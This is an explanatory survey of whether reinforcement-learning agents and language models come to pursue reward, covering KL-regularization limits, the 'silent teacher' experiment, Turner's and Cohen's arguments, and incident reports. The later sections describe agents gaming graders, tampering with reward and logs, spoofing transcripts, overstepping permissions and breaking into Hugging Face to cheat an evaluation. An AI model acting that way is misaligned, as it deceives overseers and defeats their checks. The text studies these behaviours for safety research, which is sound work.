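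*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of leading language models used this method, with a model trained to predict human text as the base policy. The paper argues that the method becomes unreliable when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator of the people the designer trusts.

Suppose a person would never press a particular button, but the imitator can't be sure of this and presses it with probability 0.01. The person's behaviour diverges from the imitator's by only 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks almost perfect. An agent can then press the button with certainty while diverging from the imitator by 4.6 nats, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

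An imitator with more data might seem less likely to make such mistakes. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows why this helps so little if the imitator uses the universal prior. It concerns an event $E$ that happens for the first time after a history $h$, and any target value $v$ below the best the agent could achieve. Some policy then exceeds $v$ and has a KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than

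$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big).$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, $U$ is the agent's utility function, and $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the Bayesian mixture assigns to the history so far. The constant $d$ accounts for the length of the code for a planning algorithm and should be small.

The proof takes any program that models the demonstrator and adds an instruction to switch to maximizing $U$ once $E$ has happened. The new program is longer by at most the number of bits in the formula. Demonstrations before $E$ can't change the odds between the two programs. If the extra length is 30 bits, the imitator assigns a probability of at least about one in a billion to the demonstrator starting to maximize $U$ after $E$. An agent that adopts this policy diverges from the imitator by about 21 nats. This divergence is incurred only once, so over a million steps it averages 0.00002 nats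 per step.

The bound doesn't depend on how many demonstrations the imitator has seen. More data can only make simple unprecedented events harder to find, and does so extremely slowly. For example, reaching step $10^{100}$ is an event with a very short description, and equally simple numbers always lie further ahead. The agent can save its budget by imitating people until such an event occurs. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

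Quantilization can fail for the same reason. If the imitator gives a reward-maximizing plan a probability of 0.001, a quantilizer that picks from the best 0.1 per cent may choose that plan every time.

The theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward can stay within a modest KL budget, but not that the policy is dangerous. For the claim that it is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues rely partly on the earlier argument that an agent can make maximal reward secure only by controlling whatever might interrupt it. The main problem would remain if the limit were on the total difference in probabilities instead of KL divergence, because the agent would make only reward-maximizing actions more likely, even if the base policy imitated people perfectly.

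### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that they considered nearly state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent received this rating as a reward between 0 and 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), over which the agent could freely distribute a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

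With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gives the agent a reward of 0.5, and if both sides stay silent, many such replies fit into one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. It used most of its 20 nats in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't keep it up as reliably.

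In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent of cases and above the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent. It rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent in 82.3 per cent. After further training on 512-token conversations, with the same total budgets but half the budget per token, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

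They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from had a teacher who kept responding with silence. If so, the agent diverged further from real teachers than from the model of them. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple behaviour that people wouldn't show while diverging little from a model that imitates them. It doesn't test whether maximizing reward is itself simple enough to stay within the limit on divergence, since silence is simple for other reasons. Language models also tend to continue any repetition, which may partly explain the result.

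### Regularizing to a cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. As long as the true demonstrator model is among those the imitator considers plausible, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The agent's divergence from the demonstrator is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator, and giving any probability to an action the demonstrator would never take makes the divergence infinite. If no policy stays within the divergence limit, the agent has to ask a person to choose.

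This protects better against things people never do than against things they do very rarely. Even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about one half. A designer who worries about such events needs a much smaller budget, which further limits how much the agent can improve on people.

In 2024, nobody knew how to build a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of different models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend using one where a mistake could be catastrophic. They expect the design to allow "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

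A competitor with a looser constraint could get more reward and wouldn't have to keep people available to answer questions. But in the teaching experiment, doubling the budget produced a teacher that GPT-3.5 usually judged worse. Loosening the constraint helps a competitor only while higher reward still means better work, and a competitor who looks only at the reward won't notice when it no longer does.

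## How far the results apply to trained neural networks

AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter put the sum of rewards into its formula. Nobody writes such a formula for a large language model. Its developers first train a neural network to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that outputs that earned reward become more likely. Whether the earlier results apply to such a system depends on how closely it predicts and plans like a Bayesian agent, and on whether it pursues reward at all. A network could resemble AIXI in one of these respects but not the other.

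### The case for transfer

Everitt and Hutter argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the Bayesian ideal, so they expect agents to reason in a more Bayesian way as they become more intelligent. They also roughly compare a network's parameter settings to an agent's hypotheses, and the network's tendency to favour some settings over others to a prior. But networks learn imperfectly from new data, and Everitt and Hutter warn against drawing strong conclusions about practical agents from Bayesian results.

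Their argument is about how an agent reasons, not which goal it pursues. A robot whose only goal is clean floors gains as much from accurate forecasts as one whose only goal is reward, so even a network that reasoned perfectly could have a different goal from AIXI's.

Training a network to predict sequences can produce Bayesian predictions even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. In training, the network receives a larger penalty the lower the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Suppose half the training sequences come from a source that always produces a 1, and the other half come from a fair coin. Of the sequences that begin with a 1, five in six continue with another 1, and the network minimizes its average penalty by matching this frequency. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because after one 1 the constant source has a weight of 2/3, and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

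Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied this idea to the universal prior. They generated training data by running random programs on a universal machine, so that simple patterns appeared about as often as the universal prior would predict. Since some programs never stop, they cut each one off after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They proved that the network's predictions would converge to a version of Solomonoff's if these limits and the amount of data grew without bound, the network could represent the best predictor, and training always found it.

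They also trained five kinds of network in three sizes. One test used sources with limited memory, for which the context-tree method in MC-AIXI-CTW gives the exact Bayesian predictions. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and the largest one matched that method. On the random programs, where nobody can compute the ideal predictions, larger networks did better than smaller ones. Transformers trained on these programs also became slightly more accurate at tasks they had not been trained on, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

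*From AGI to ASI* extends the argument to language models by treating pretraining on internet-scale data as a limited approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. Adding a planner to such a predictor would give something like AIXI. The paper doesn't settle how far today's agent software and reinforcement learning supply that planner, and it calls the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately explain how to build a modern engine.

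### What an approximate predictor can miss

The 2024 experiments also showed that a trained network can differ from an ideal predictor. The networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024, even for the limited-memory sources on which the largest had matched the Bayesian predictor. A longer sequence only gives an ideal predictor more evidence. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

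*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows how large such failures can be. Suppose an opening string has a probability of one in a million under the Bayesian mixture, and a predictor copies the mixture except for the 10,000 symbols after that string, where it guesses blindly. Its expected penalty over the whole sequence would rise by at most 0.01 bits, so its developers would hardly notice. But in an environment that always begins with that string, each blind guess between 0 and 1 adds 1/2 to the total squared error, for a total of 5,000. If that environment has a prior weight of one in a million, the exact mixture's total error there is at most about 14.

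The extra error, averaged over all environments by their prior weights, stays proportional to the small overall penalty. A network can therefore do very well on broad benchmarks but badly in a rare situation. Developers can add training data only for the rare situations they foresee.

An opportunity to tamper with a reward may be one of these situations. The theorems for exact Bayesian agents don't determine what a network will do there, and it may behave better or worse than they suggest. Similarly, the result that a KL limit fails to constrain an agent when the base policy is a universal imitator doesn't determine what happens with a real imitator, which may give simple unprecedented behaviour much more or much less probability than the universal prior would.

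Some researchers doubt that networks approximate the universal prior in any meaningful sense. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* reports Sterkenburg's 2018 conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good prediction doesn't show that a network weights explanations by the length of their programs. An ordinary file compressor also favours simple strings, but does so by exploiting statistical repetition.

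These objections count against any result that depends on the exact weights of the universal prior, such as the arguments about malign hypotheses. They matter less for the ambiguity of reward data, because if two explanations fit all the data, any learner needs something else to choose between them, whether or not its prior is universal.

### What reward does to a network

The alignment researcher Alex Turner questions whether a trained network would pursue reward at all (*Reward is not the optimization target*, 2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default.

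His reason is the way training works. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms, a network with parameters $\theta$ takes an action $a$ after a history $h$ and earns a reward $r$. The algorithm then changes the parameters as follows:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(a\mid h).$$

The last factor is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. Because the reward only scales the change, the network doesn't have to receive it as an input or represent it. AIXI, by contrast, receives a reward in every percept and ranks its plans by the total reward it predicts.

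Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations the robot's network was just using, such as those that process the position of the trash and the movement of its arm. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it still has no particular reason to press it, because training has strengthened decisions about trash, not buttons. It may even foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and that less trash would then end up in the can. The realistic agent in the section on self-modification protects its goal in the same way.

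Such a robot could still seek power, so it isn't necessarily safe. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that it would probably try to control the button anyway, to keep anyone from changing its goal of collecting trash.

Training also can't strengthen an action the network never takes. If a network would tamper with its reward once in a billion episodes, a training run of a million episodes has about a one in a thousand chance of including any tampering. AIXI can value tampering it has never tried, because its hypotheses predict the result. Turner points out that the theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy require the agent to try everything, which would quickly kill an agent in the real world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter reached a similar conclusion about asymptotically optimal agents.

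Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected people for genetic fitness, yet people don't generally try to maximize it.

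As far as Turner knows, AIXI isn't the limit of any real intelligence trained by reinforcement learning, so he considers its behaviour irrelevant to alignment in practice. But in 2023 he added a note that his essay is about algorithms, such as REINFORCE, that don't use a model of the environment. He also expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, though not primarily. He grants that training on a wide range of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, since reward may be one of the few things that tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. He had not yet analysed what happens when the network starts out as a pretrained language model.

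### Why a capable agent might pursue reward anyway

Cohen responded to Turner's argument in the Hear This Idea interview, where he returned to his example of an agent that faces one new video game after another. Such an agent must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as information about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with whatever produces that observation. Cohen considers an agent that uses an observation this way to be maximizing reward, even if others describe it differently. He also doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

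Cohen thinks part of the disagreement is about words. Others say that a program simply wants to win at chess, while he says that it believes reward comes from winning. The two descriptions predict the same moves as long as nothing could change that belief. He prefers his own because it shows how strong a bias the program needs to rule out every other source of reward. If the bias is weaker, he expects a capable agent to test the alternatives, while Turner expects an agent with an established goal to avoid anything that would change that goal.

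Cohen accepts that people don't maximize genetic fitness, but he attributes this to evolution being slow and crude. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough to affect how people evolve. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a future that contains sperm banks, find which policies do well there, and adjust the agent before it encounters one. This argument applies to algorithms that train on simulated futures scored by predicted reward, but not to a network that learns only from real, graded attempts, because such a network gets no practice in situations that haven't occurred.

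Systems that plan are harder to fit into Turner's account. For example, a chess program that searches for the moves with the highest predicted value chooses its actions much as AIXI does. Everitt and Hutter add that the distinction between agents with and without a model is somewhat blurred, because a network may have to model its environment implicitly to predict reward.

Language models also contain information about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the term situational awareness for a system's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances when it chooses actions. This includes knowledge of how people train it and which behaviour its supervisors want. In their test, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of questions about these subjects. A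 model that can already reason about its grader may do so during training, and if this raises its reward, training will strengthen the tendency.

The trash robot, by contrast, had no computations about reward that pressing the button could strengthen. Turner has since accepted that pretraining matters here. He now considers pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

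### What training would have to select for

Suppose one network tries to complete its tasks and another tries to satisfy whatever grades them. If the grader is right in every training episode, both networks earn the same rewards, so the update rule has no basis for selecting one over the other. This is the same ambiguity as the earlier one between the world hypothesis and the signal hypothesis, but here it concerns which network training produces. AIXI could test which hypothesis is correct, but the result of training depends on which kind of network the algorithm finds more easily.

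Real graders make mistakes. If a grader accepts wrong answers in one per cent of a million episodes, then in up to 10,000 of them a network that tries to satisfy the grader can earn more reward than one that tries to answer correctly. A network can also learn to exploit a recurring flaw by habit, without representing the grader at all. A fixed habit is less useful when the flaws differ from task to task, and the network then benefits from working out how each grader behaves. Training on many kinds of tasks with imperfect graders is therefore the condition most likely to produce a network that pursues the grader's approval in general.

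Ngo and colleagues argue that when developers penalize a network's misbehaviour, they also reward misbehaviour that nobody notices. To benefit, a network has to predict what its supervisors will check, and more capable networks should be better at that.

Even a network that pursues approval may lack the motive for seizing power that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne described in 2022. Their argument applies only to an agent that cares about reward over a long future. If a network cares only about the grade for its current task, it gains nothing from protecting next year's grades. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks would make the motive more likely if it made the network care about a longer future.

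### What current systems have done

A system that cheats on a test may be pursuing reward, trying to succeed at what it takes to be its task, or repeating something that worked in training. The same behaviour often fits more than one of these explanations. They are easiest to tell apart when the task, the reward and the habit from training each favour a different action.

Ngo and colleagues describe a small experiment with such a situation. An agent earned reward by opening boxes, each of which required a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use, even though they earned no reward. So the agent was following a habit or a goal that had accompanied reward in training. This supports Turner's view, though the agent was far simpler than a language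 model.

Language models trained on human ratings often agree with views the user has stated, whether or not those views are true. Raters tend to like agreement, so a learned habit of agreeing is enough to explain this behaviour. A model that aimed for high ratings would also agree with users, so the behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model has that aim.

Anthropic tested reward tampering more directly. It trained a language model on a series of tasks that could be gamed, starting with simple gaming, such as telling users what they want to hear, and moving on to more serious forms. It then gave the model a chance to edit its own reward function. The model almost never did, even though the function was obviously open to abuse. A determined reward maximizer would have done so far more often. The few edits it made could come from a weak interest in reward, or they could extend the gaming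 habits it had just learned.

More recent evidence comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, which studied agents doing long and difficult work at several companies. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that when agents faced hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or to appear to have done so. An agent that oversteps its permissions to finish a job is pursuing task success, even if its operators would object to the method. If an agent only makes the job look finished, it is not pursuing task success, and its behaviour suggests either an interest in the grader's approval or a habit from training in which appearances were enough.

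METR knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. This fits Turner's view, and it also fits Cohen's, because Cohen doesn't expect agents to try before they are likely to succeed. In the interview he said that an agent unable to take over would be shut off if it did anything that looked bad, so trying would be a poor way to maximize reward.

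In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found when they investigated the agents' behavior. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then worked together for several days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs as part of the effort.

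The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the break-in as an attempt to steal the evaluation's solutions. According to METR's later reconstruction, as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. The difference matters because an agent may steal solutions without thinking about the scorer, but agents that already have a way to cheat and spend days studying the scorer are paying attention to the process that decides whether their result counts.

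The incident is the closest of these examples to the behaviour that Cohen predicts, but it doesn't show that the agents valued reward for its own sake. An evaluation score may not change a network's parameters, so it isn't necessarily a reward in the technical sense. The agents may have wanted an accepted result in this one evaluation. They may also have learned a habit of examining automated scorers in earlier training. The least plausible explanation is that they were pursuing the intended task, since a cheat that the scorer accepts doesn't demonstrate the skill the evaluation was meant to measure.

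The agents also didn't all behave alike. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the forum version of the report, includes the reasoning of one agent that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Another had already helped with the break-in but vetoed a plan to deceive people. A reward maximizer would refuse only if it expected taking part to lower its reward. These agents seem to have learned other dispositions that sometimes outweighed their interest in the score.

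What agents write about their reasons is useful but not fully reliable evidence. METR found in June that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, which helps people monitor them. In the Hugging Face case, however, seven per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Even an honest transcript can be unclear. A model that writes about getting a high reward may mean only that it is trying to do well, or it may be repeating a common idea about AI from its training text.

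According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to record such incidents and to investigate, ideally with independent researchers, which "motives" lay behind the worst ones and how training and deployment produced them. Researchers could help by testing whether a model is a reward optimizer under Turner's definition. They could offer it many varied choices between finishing a task that nobody will score and getting a full score for a task it hasn't done, without telling it which to prefer. A model that reliably took the score would meet the definition if that score was also its reward. If it took the score only in tasks that resembled its training, a learned habit would be the better explanation.
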